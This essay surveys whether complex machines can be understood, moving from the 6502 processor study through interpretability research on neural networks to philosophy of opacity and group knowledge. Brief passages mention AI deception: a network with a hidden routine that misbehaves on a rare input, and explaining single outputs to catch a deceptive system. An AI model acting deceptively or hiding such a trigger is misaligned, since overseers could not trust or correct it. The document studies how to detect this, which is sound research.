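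Jonas and Kording also describe their use of the methods as naive. They applied each one once, in a standard way, and didn't follow up the results. A careful neuroscientist who found a transistor tuned to brightness might have tested it at the same brightness during a different stage of the game, and the apparent tuning could have disappeared. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that the methods can't produce understanding, but a weaker defence of published work that reports a tuning curve without further tests.

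Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Science News that the comparison with a brain was "provocative, but misleading". Brains vary in how they respond to the same situation, they have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and their connections change as they learn. Jonas and Kording agree that people should be careful about generalising from processors, but reply that most of the differences ought to make the processor easier to study, because it is small, it behaves the same way every time, and an experimenter can record or change anything in it.

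The reply works for randomness and spare circuits, which only make a brain harder to analyse. But Sejnowski also pointed out that a computer's software is separate from its hardware, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware". This matters for the damage experiment, because everything specific to Donkey Kong was on the cartridge, which Jonas and Kording left intact. An animal stores what it has learned in the connections between its cells, so damage to those connections could destroy one skill and spare the others. The search for a Donkey Kong transistor therefore could not have succeeded, whereas a search for cells specialised in recognising faces could. The misleading tuning curves and the errors about influence don't depend on this difference, so they are better evidence against the methods.

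Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, raises a different worry about testing methods on systems that people already understand. She argues that researchers who know the answer may believe that a method led them to it when they relied partly on what they already knew. They may also prefer methods that find the simple mechanisms they expect, and a brain may use mechanisms that nobody has thought of. She would rather test methods on trained neural networks, even though nobody knows how those work. Researchers would use a method to form a hypothesis about the network, then design a new experiment that could prove the hypothesis wrong.

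Lindsay's argument is a good reason to distrust Jonas and Kording's successes, such as finding the clock, which they recognised from a list of known signals. It is a much weaker reason to dismiss their failures, because knowing the answer should have made it easier to find, and most of the methods still didn't lead to it. Knowing the system also makes a failure easier to establish. Jonas and Kording could say for certain that the tuning curves were misleading because they knew what the transistors did.

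### Looking for an adder, and checking that it is one

Jonas and Kording suggest that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) draws the same lesson from their study, and concludes that they lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs, rather than data. An engineer with such a theory could look through the netlist for eight similar groups of gates connected in a chain, try all eight input combinations on each group, and compare the outputs with the truth table of a full adder.

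A theory can also be wrong, and someone who expects adders may see them where there are none. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) start from the 6502 study and ask how researchers can tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one. They built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, then made versions in which the explanation deliberately no longer matched the system. They tested more than 30 measures of explanation quality, and only those based on intervening in the system reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones.

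In an adder, for example, a researcher might test the explanation that a certain wire is 1 when there is a carry. The researcher sets the carry to 1 in the explanation and works out the sum, then forces the real wire to 1 and checks that the circuit gives the same sum. If the sums differ, the explanation is wrong about that wire. This procedure would expose the pair of faulty cells that send and read the carry backwards, even though their sums all come out right, because forcing the wire between them to 1 would make the second cell act as if there were no carry.

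Méloux and colleagues found that even these tests were reliable only if researchers also interfered with the parts that the explanation leaves out. A claim that 72 gates do the adding implies that the other gates don't affect the sum, and researchers have to check that too. The measure that Méloux's team developed includes this check. It passed every test and could give a stable result from as few as 30 interventions. The team designed both the measure and the tests, so other researchers need to confirm these results. The team also worked out by hand which low-level parts correspond to which terms in each explanation. Researchers studying an unfamiliar system would have to discover this.

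## Trained neural networks as machines nobody designed part by part

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, doubted in 2018 that a capable trained network would have parts that people could usefully describe. Commenting on Filan's original post, he pointed out that programmers often find it easier to write new code than to understand somebody else's, especially if the author wasn't trying to make it readable. He had rewritten a whole compression routine in his code library because he couldn't figure out a bug in it. He hoped the new version was easier to understand, but it was significantly slower.

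Dai expected much worse from a human-level AI system that developers had trained only for capability. He guessed that its pseudocode would have so many modules, with so many interactions between them, that no person or team could understand it. He called this "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the superintelligence is the training process. Developers could also train for understandability, but judging it takes a lot of resources, and training for it usually reduces performance somewhat. Dai thought adding this goal would make the training problem much harder, and maybe impossible.

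Filan replied that he hoped to find a fairly simple quantity that developers could reward during training to make networks understandable. Dai had suggested the more modest plan of training the modules separately and analysing only the small ones that matter most for safety. Filan feared that this might not work, because developers might not know how to combine many small modules, and a few large modules would each be hard to understand.

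### What a chip company has and a network's developers lack

Intel's engineers start from a specification, but the developers of a language model (a network trained to predict the next piece of text) start from a score for how well it predicts. The score doesn't specify how the network should add two numbers, or even that it should be able to add.

Intel also chose its processor's modules and documented their interfaces. A network's developers choose how many layers it has and what kind of arithmetic each one does, but not what each layer is for. The layers pass long lists of numbers to one another, and no document explains what the numbers mean. Researchers also can't ask the engineer who built a particular part, because no engineer built it.

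*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need to design only a neural network's training process, and in almost all cases don't understand the mechanisms it produces. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), the Harvard researcher Martin Wattenberg compares this to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without knowing how it works.

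Developers know a great deal about the lower levels. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that the hardware consists of ordinary logic gates and that the software carries out a well-defined series of matrix multiplications. But nobody can read off the procedure that the weights make this arithmetic carry out.

A trained network may also use a procedure that no engineer would have looked for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, rather than the carrying a person might have expected. Testing groups of neurons against the truth table of a full adder would therefore have found no match, and researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

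### Early searches for modules

In work that Shah and Filan discussed in 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI made the first detailed attempt to find a network's parts. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, and found neurons that detect curves at particular angles and others that detect the windows, bodies and wheels of cars. A neuron in a later layer combines the window, body and wheel detectors to detect whole cars. Its weights are higher for windows in the upper part of its input and for wheels in the lower part, so the researchers could read this piece of the network almost like a diagram.

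Members of the team later set the weights of some curve detectors by hand, following their own explanation, and the result behaved much like the original. By the replacement criterion that Jonas and Kording mention, they understood that part.

But the car detector also shows why the rest was hard. In the next layer, the network spreads its information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Another neuron responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. A researcher who finds a dog neuron therefore can't assume that it only detects dogs, whereas an engineer who finds an adder in a processor can expect it only to add. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that larger built-in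 units, such as whole layers, aren't the right units for dividing up a network either.

Filan and his colleagues tried to measure modularity without first deciding what the modules do. In papers from 2020 and 2021, they used software to sort a network's neurons into groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. For each group, they divided the strength of the connections leaving it by the strength of all its connections, then added up the results. If a group's connections have a total strength of 100, and those leaving the group account for 20, it contributes 0.2 to the sum. A lower sum means a more modular network. They compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

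Many trained networks were more modular than their shuffled copies, especially small networks whose weakest connections the researchers had removed during training. The team could also make small networks more modular by rewarding modularity during training, with little loss of accuracy. Filan had found a simple quantity that developers could reward, but it was less clear that rewarding it makes networks understandable, because a group of neurons can have few outside connections and still do nothing that anyone can describe. The same software would probably find the eight cells of a ripple-carry adder, since the gates in each cell connect mostly to one another, but it wouldn't show that the cells add.

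### Tracing one answer at a time

To deal with superposition, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, stopped treating neurons as the parts of a network and trained a second system to find better parts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

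This kind of language model, called a transformer, splits text into short pieces called tokens. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its other main layers, which contain the neurons, process each token separately. The researchers trained a replacement for the neurons, made of up to 30 million "features", to reproduce the neurons' output using only a few features per token, about 235 on average. People can often label a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

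For a single prompt, the researchers then work out how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer, and they call the result an attribution graph. Even for a short prompt, the graph can have millions of connections, so software removes the weaker ones, typically leaving about a tenth of the features and other points in the graph. The researchers group similar features by hand, then test the explanation by suppressing or activating those features in the original model.

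In one prompt, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step route was only part of the mechanism. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet in another case, features for the final word, "rabbit", were active before the second line began.

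Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them insight they found satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even their successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The features are an imperfect substitute for the neurons. In a smaller test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of prompts from a set that excluded the easiest ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add a correction wherever the two differ. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but it falls short of Filan's definition of a faithful description because the match depends partly on corrections nobody can interpret. For one disguised request for malicious software, the graph for the disguised words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers couldn't trace why the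 model refused.

The graphs also take as given which tokens the attention layers draw information from. They show what information moved between tokens, but not why. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified that option.

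Addition gives the clearest comparison with a designed machine. The researchers ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, some features estimated the rough size of the answer. Others worked like a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 give a sum ending in 5. Later features combined the rough size and the last digit to get 95. The model did not carry digits from one column to the next, and almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers.

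By checking each feature against every sum, the researchers also discovered that they had mislabelled several. For example, they had thought the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for subjects like refusals, where nobody can list all the inputs.

An attribution graph is closer to the trace of 11 + 6 through the adder than to the proof that the adder works for every input. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the connections between features without choosing a prompt. This worked fairly well for addition, but they found most other connections hard to understand. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that anyone can use to test the method on models whose weights are public.

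### Networks trained to be easier to read

OpenAI has tested something close to Filan's original hope. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network, about 1 in 1,000 in the most extreme models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the network can't easily spread a concept over many neurons.

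The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, software removed as much of the network as it could without spoiling the answers. The circuits that remained were about one-sixteenth the size of those from ordinary ("dense") networks that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and a second outputs a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single mark. An attention layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's output from there to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across the tasks, the network still performed well when the researchers switched off everything outside the task's circuit,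 but performed badly when they switched off only that circuit.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside another list. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and predicted that the network would wrongly close a long nested list with one bracket. It did, and similarly capable dense networks made the same mistake. Filan had hoped that developers would discover failures in this way.

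These results support Dai's objection about the resources required, but not his suspicion that the task might be impossible. For a network of a given size, removing more weights made the circuits simpler and the predictions worse. A larger network could have both simpler circuits and better predictions, but sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse networks are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They also chose the three circuits they explained by hand because those circuits looked simple.

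In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested individual weights to see how much of such a network people can describe without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the network's predictions changed. An AI model then proposed short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking", and software tested each rule.

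Suppose the network's average error is 2.00 with the weight and 2.10 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.02, the rule accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply should then do little. If that lowers the error to 2.09, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. A weight passed if its rule accounted for at least 75% of its effect, at most 25% lay outside the rule, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text, which excludes rules such as "always". The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed reliably on new text.

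| Network | Share of its weights that are zero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | About 99% | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | About 98% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | None | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | None | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they are the fairest comparison. Sparse training made a weight about six times as likely to have a reliable rule, but more than 90% of the nonzero weights in the sparse version still had none. A rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

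### AI agents and networks with known answers

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used AI to write their rules because no person could examine tens of thousands of weights. Other researchers have given AI agents more of the work, including designing the experiments. The agents' explanations are hard to check because nobody has a correct account of an ordinary trained network to compare them with, like the one Jonas and Kording had for the 6502.

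One solution is to build a network from a known program. A compiler called Tracr translates short programs into transformers, so the researcher knows what each part does. One program calculates what fraction of the letters so far are "x". The first component marks each x with a 1 and everything else with a 0, and the second averages these numbers. Tracr's networks have unnatural weights, so researchers retrained them to make InterpBench, a collection of networks whose components do the same jobs but whose weights look more like those of ordinary networks.

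Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of these networks, with 163 components in total. They told an agent which components mattered and gave it a few examples of inputs and outputs. The agent had to propose what each component did, test its idea by interfering with the network, and try again if the idea failed the test. They tested four AI models as the agent.

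| What the researchers measured | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Components placed in the right one of five categories | 67% | 79% |
| Average score for written descriptions of components | 25 out of 100 | 59 out of 100 |
| Tasks described correctly | 25% | 83% |
| Attempts to run code that worked | 52% | 93% |

An agent could earn part of some of these scores without understanding the network. Putting every component in the most common category would be right 44% of the time, and an agent might guess a network's task from the examples alone. The written descriptions are therefore the best measure of mechanistic understanding, and even the best model scored only 59 on them. The stronger models usually had reasonable first ideas but often failed to test them properly.

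The networks were also easy to explain because each has about two important components, and a person had planned what each component does. Khan and colleagues therefore also tested the agents on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained model. The best agent correctly explained 8 of the circuit's 10 components. However, other researchers had already published an analysis of this circuit, so the AI model behind the agent might have seen the answer during training.

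Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found that this worry is justified. They compared an agent's explanations of six circuits with published ones. The agent did fairly well, but the AI model behind it showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. Although the agent used its tools about 14 times per component, it did no better than the same model answering straight away from a fixed set of experimental results.

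The published explanations weren't always right either. One analysis had described a component as attending to the previous token. When Haklay and colleagues tested the component on 150 samples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published explanation would have lost marks.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a more positive result, in which repeated experiments produced better explanations than a single attempt. Their agent mainly explained single features rather than how components work together, and they judged its explanations by further tests on the model instead of by agreement with earlier papers. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither shows that an agent can explain a whole network.

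### Several explanations for one network

Several explanations of the same network may all look correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every candidate explanation.

The researchers found many sub-networks that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and several consistent ways to label the neurons in each. They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. A circuit can compute XOR in more than one way. For instance, it can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check separately for each of the two input combinations that should give 1. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms, and the network matched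 both perfectly, each in several places. When they changed values inside the network, its outputs changed as each algorithm predicted.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example of how rival explanations arise. Two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off either component, the other still gives the right output. So "A does it" and "B does it" both pass the usual test, and preferring the smallest explanation doesn't help because they are equally small. Interfering with one component at a time shows that the correct explanation includes both. When the input is 0, forcing either component to 1 makes the output 1, which couldn't happen if only the other component mattered.

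Researchers have found spare parts of this kind in larger networks, where some components take over when others are switched off. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with network size that some very different ones are bound to give almost the same output.

Whether this matters depends on how the circuits differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studies models with up to 1.4 billion weights and finds circuits made of different parts that carry out the same function. This disagreement is fairly harmless, like the difference between two netlists for the same adder. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports a more serious disagreement. Varying seven choices that a researcher could reasonably make either way produced circuits that are not interchangeable. *Are Causal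 Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a language model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. In one of its tests, two standard ways of switching off neurons led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

### What understanding costs, and how much to aim for

Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of the three circuits they explained. At the salary Shah assumed in 2020, that is about $1,000 per circuit, compared with his estimate of $2.5 million for InceptionV1. But each circuit covers only one small task, and the network takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train as a comparable ordinary one. Much of the work has moved from interpreting the network to training it. Anthropic's method also requires a lot of training at the start, because researchers have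 to train the features before they can trace anything, but they can then reuse the features for any number of prompts.

Explaining a small piece of a network therefore probably takes less work than it used to. There is no good evidence that understanding a whole network now takes less work relative to training it. None of these projects fully explained a capable model, so nobody can calculate the ratio that Shah and Filan argued about.

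Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a complete explanation. Gao and colleagues say their ultimate goal is full mechanistic understanding. They object that other methods make circuits readable by hiding computations that people only partly understand, so a circuit may reflect the researchers' choices as well as the model. Their bracket example is a good argument for working at the lowest level, because the failure on long lists follows from the averaging step, and a coarser description such as "counts the brackets" would have hidden the failure.

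Others would accept any understanding that is useful in practice. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. In late 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads this kind of research at Google DeepMind, announced that his team had moved from trying to reverse engineer whole networks to working on problems where it could measure whether its methods helped. A practical standard also makes it less of a problem when several explanations fit the same network. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any of them that lets them predict or control the network.

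Gao and colleagues see a use for the narrower aim too. They think understanding one of the most capable models across everything it was trained on would take too many resources, so they suggest building a sparse counterpart that covers only an important area, such as deception. They also admit that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which is close to what Dai feared.

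The weakness of the narrower approach is that researchers have to choose which inputs to study. In Filan's RSA-2048 example, an explanation could be correct for every input researchers can assemble today and still leave out the routine that makes the network misbehave.

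## Transparent to whom, at what depth and for what purpose

Researchers who disagree about how much of a network to explain often want explanations for different purposes. Philosophers had already faced the same difficulty with large computer simulations. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". These are roughly the facts about the process that matter for what the person wants to know.

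By this definition, the Pentium's divider was opaque to Intel's engineers when they released the chip, but a year later they knew enough to correct it. It was still opaque to Nicely after he had traced his wrong answers to it. Kästner and Crook (2024) note in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that opacity depends on people's interests as well as their knowledge. The Spectre flaw, for example, mattered to people who needed to keep passwords secret, but not to those who only needed correct sums.

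People can't always tell whether a system is opaque to them. Before the Spectre attacks, many processor designers would probably have said they knew everything relevant about what a processor does after a wrong guess. The definition also makes a process opaque to anyone who is missing even one relevant fact. Almost every large machine is therefore opaque to everyone who works on it, and the definition can't rank a laptop as more transparent than a neural network.

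Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to a person whose nature makes it impossible for them to know all the relevant facts. Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, ask whether some processes are opaque to any possible knower. They imagine a being that calculates so much faster than people that it could work through every step of a simulation or a neural network. Because the code determines each step, neither is opaque in this absolute sense. This is little help to developers, who need an explanation short enough for people to follow.

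### The algorithm, the code and the run

In 2004 Humphreys suggested that a process would become transparent if a person could slow it down and examine every step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed isn't the problem, since people can read a program's log after it has finished. The log of a long program might take more than a lifetime to check, and someone who did finish might still not see how the steps combine to produce the result. The unordered list of 72 NAND gates is a small example of this second difficulty.

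Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a system carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data.

These distinctions fit the processor faults well. Intel's engineers knew the Pentium's division algorithm, which was sound, but they were wrong about the table that the circuit used to carry it out, so they lacked structural transparency. A data-centre chip with a manufacturing defect calls for run transparency, because the fault isn't in the algorithm or the design. Creel's own example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the computer's memory and cause errors that nobody could find by reading the program.

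She also describes a case much like Nicely's comparison of a Pentium with a 486. Cosmologists calculated the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and differences between the results led them to coding errors that nobody had noticed.

Creel argues that a person can have any one of the three kinds of transparency without the others. This is clearly true in some cases. Tim Coe, for example, worked out much of the Pentium's division method without seeing its circuit. But it's hard to see how anyone could know how a circuit carries out an algorithm without knowing the algorithm. Someone with only the 6502's netlist knows every connection, but that doesn't seem to amount to structural transparency, since Creel herself says that being able to read the code isn't enough.

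Run transparency also covers different things. Creel applies it to Google's DeepDream, which researchers used to generate pictures of the features an image classifier responds to. Its pictures of dumbbells included arms, probably because the training photographs showed people lifting the weights. The pictures revealed something about the training data, whereas the telescope's problem was in the hardware. An engineer would investigate these two faults differently.

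A trained network usually lacks functional transparency, because its developers don't know the algorithm it has learned. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) says that an explanation of that algorithm should match the network's intermediate values, layer by layer, as well as its outputs. This rules out "eight full adders" as an explanation of the circuit in which the faults in two cells cancel out.

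Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that their approach depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn when they generalise to new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Wei Dai, who predicts incomprehensible spaghetti code, in effect rejects the principle for the most capable systems. So far, researchers have explained only small networks, such as the one that adds with Fourier transforms, or small parts of large ones, so their successes don't settle whether the principle is true.

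### Simulating the whole or understanding the parts

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation for an input in a reasonable time. He calls it decomposable if each of its inputs, parameters and calculations has an intuitive explanation. He also considers whether people understand the training process, for example well enough to prove that it will reach a single solution.

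Simulatability depends on size, so Lipton doesn't accept that some types of model are always easier to understand than neural networks. A very large decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact network. He also notes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the time needed to use it. If every question has two answers, a tree 20 questions deep can have about a million endings, yet each decision takes only 20 steps. A person could easily follow one decision without knowing what the rest of the tree does. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses Lipton's categories and keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth.

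An eight-bit adder passes this test, but even the 6502 fails it. If a person needed one second to work out the state of each transistor, one clock cycle would take about an hour, and one second of an Atari game would take more than 130 years. If transparency required simulating the whole machine, nobody would have understood a commercial processor.

Decomposability has the opposite weakness, because a machine can satisfy it without anyone understanding the whole, as with the 72 NAND gates. Lipton also warns that the explanation of a part may depend on the other parts. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes old age, because old people are more likely to get both the vaccine and the flu.

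Anyone could calculate the outputs of the tiny XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues studied by hand in a few minutes, but this wouldn't reveal what each neuron is for. This suggests that a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, although a 2019 survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, treats any simulatable model as decomposable too.

Filan's definition combines the two ideas, since it requires people to simulate only the smallest pieces and to understand everything larger through its parts. His standard can therefore apply to a machine that nobody could simulate as a whole.

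### Understanding that no single person has

Filan also allowed different people to understand different pieces. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig described a similar division in a physics paper whose 99 authors had measured how long certain subatomic particles last. No single author could have done all the work, and many had to trust colleagues in specialities they didn't share. Hardwig thought that either people can know something without having the evidence for it themselves, or the knowledge belongs to the group.

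The number in a physics paper is easy to pass on, but understanding is harder to share. The philosopher Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why something is true can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Suppose an engineer tells a manager that a divider works because every step keeps the remainder in range. The manager now knows the reason, but probably couldn't say which of 16 entries missing from the divider's table would cause errors. So an organisation can't share understanding just by sending everyone the conclusions.

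Philosophers disagree about whether a group can understand something that its members don't. Kenneth Boyd distinguishes a deflationary account, on which a group understands something only if most or all of its members do, from an inflationary one, on which its understanding doesn't depend solely on theirs. On the deflationary account, Intel doesn't understand its own processors. But its engineers can find a fault in one, predict the effects of a change and answer new questions about the design, which are the abilities Hills looks for in a person.

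Humphreys's definition suggests a more exact way to put the disagreement. Let K(X, i) mean that person X knows relevant fact i. The demand for one expert is

∃X ∀i K(X, i)

which says that some person knows every relevant fact. The demand that Filan made is closer to

∀i ∃X K(X, i)

which says that for every relevant fact, some person knows it. The second is much easier to satisfy. But the relevant facts have to include how the parts affect one another, and at Pratt & Whitney some of those were missing. The formula also doesn't require the people to talk. Before 2018, specialists knew most of the facts behind Spectre, but hardly anyone had put them together. A group needs some way to bring its members' knowledge to bear on the same problem.

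A sceptic can reply that a company really has only a lot of documents and a habit of trust. Documents certainly aren't enough. If all of Intel's engineers resigned and left their files behind, the company would still have the documents but couldn't repair anything until new people had learned to use them.

Something like this happened with Fogbank, a material in an American nuclear warhead. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, it had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had left. Engineers eventually restarted production, and only then discovered that the original process had depended on an impurity that modern cleaning removed from one of the ingredients. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered. They had trusted the process because it worked, but even as a group they didn't fully understand why it did.

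The simulation software for ATLAS, an experiment at the particle physics laboratory CERN, may be an intermediate case. Boge and Grünke put it at around a million lines of code, which could become 100 million when a compiler translates it for the machine. Many people wrote parts of it, the documentation is often poor, and no small group of developers can answer questions about the whole. Physicists can still use and test it, but it may have parts that nobody currently understands.

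So the sceptic is right about some groups. Trust supports shared understanding only if someone in the group understands the part in question and can answer questions that the documents don't cover.

### A computer described in one book

Even when such people exist, an outsider may not be able to learn from them. In 1985 Niklaus Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht, computer scientists from ETH Zurich, were working at a laboratory in California, where Gutknecht had to write a compiler for a workstation. The workstation's software often failed, and he needed to know how to avoid the failures. Wirth and Gutknecht (2013) recall in *Project Oberon* that the system was too large to study and had little documentation. Its designers were in the same building, but their explanations were full of jargon and references to other parts of the system that the visitors didn't understand either.

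They decided to write their own operating system and to understand every detail of it, which limited the staff to two part-time programmers. They began programming in early 1986, released a first version in autumn 1988, and published the whole system, including its program code, in a book. For the 2013 edition Wirth also designed a processor, because the one they had used was out of production. He described it in Verilog, a hardware description language, and ran it on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can configure.

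The Oberon compiler has fewer than 2,900 lines, and the complete system, including the compiler, fits easily into one megabyte of memory. In the forum post *Oberon Operating System + Compiler + Graphic*, a user called Markus puts all the Oberon code at under 10,000 lines. If that is right, someone studying one line a minute could finish in about a month of working days. The ATLAS software would take the same person more than eight years.

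Wirth and Gutknecht got the system this small by leaving things out. Its windows can't overlap. It runs one process at a time, so a command can't be interrupted or ask the user a question after it has started. Because this prevents tasks from interfering with each other unexpectedly, Wirth and Gutknecht could omit the mechanisms other systems need to keep programs apart. They suggest sending long calculations to another computer. These are reasonable choices for a personal workstation, but a company couldn't rent out such a machine to customers who don't trust one another. Wirth wrote in 2013 that very few people would want to use a new system that competed with the established ones.

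The project's website, Project Oberon (2021), claims that one person can know and implement the whole system. This is plausible from the applications down to the Verilog, but the book doesn't explain the FPGA's transistors or the manufacturer's software that translates Verilog into a configuration for it. The system's makers also divided the work. Gutknecht wrote the chapters on tasks, the display and text, and another engineer, Paul Reed, designed the connections to devices such as the mouse. The description also needs updating when the design changes. In *An Update of the RISC5 Implementation*, Wirth (2018) moved the memory circuits out of the processor module and added a way for devices to interrupt the processor.

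Wirth also argued that complexity gives attackers places to hide back doors, and that the only safe remedy is to build a system from scratch. A small system is easier to inspect, but reading all its source code isn't enough to rule out a back door. In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described how to alter a compiler so that it secretly adds a back door to another program, and adds the same alteration to every new copy of itself. The alteration then doesn't need to appear in the compiler's source code. Since Oberon's compiler also compiles itself, a careful reader would have to check the compiled version too.

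A person who understands a whole machine can check both sides of every interface, which would have helped at Pratt & Whitney. But if that person misunderstands something, the same mistake may appear on both sides. Large teams have more interfaces to get wrong, but also more people who might notice an error.

### A chess player's reasons and a program's search

Gutknecht wanted to know why the workstation had failed on particular occasions, and found that he needed to know how it worked. These two kinds of explanation often differ. In the chess comparison from the 2020 discussion, the human player gives a reason for moving the queen, while the minimax program's explanation is a search of 918,912 moves and replies.

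Lipton would call the human player's answer a post-hoc explanation, because it doesn't show how the player's brain chose the move. People have none of the kinds of transparency he lists.

The program's report also concerns a single move, and nobody could work out the next move from it alone. The program is mechanistically transparent because of the short procedure behind the report, which applies to every position on the board. Checking this search by hand at one move a second would take more than ten days, so a person can understand the program completely and still be unable to simulate it in a reasonable time.

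The commenter who proposed the comparison doubted that it would extend to more capable systems. Simple procedures are usually too slow to be useful, and the commenter thought that understanding a real system would mostly mean understanding the tricks that make it fast. Filan replied that such tricks can have a mathematical explanation too. Chess programs support both views. Alpha-beta pruning lets a program skip moves that can't affect its choice, and programmers can prove that it finds a move as good as the full search would. But the best chess programs now also use a neural network to score positions. The search is still transparent, but nobody can explain the network in the same way.

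The commenter was mainly worried about deception, and expected it to happen when an unusual input made a system behave strangely. Explaining single outputs could catch this as it happened, whereas a description of the whole mechanism would probably be long and take a lot of work to analyse. This is a good reason to explain individual decisions while a system is running, but those explanations don't provide the evidence Filan needs before anyone deploys the system.

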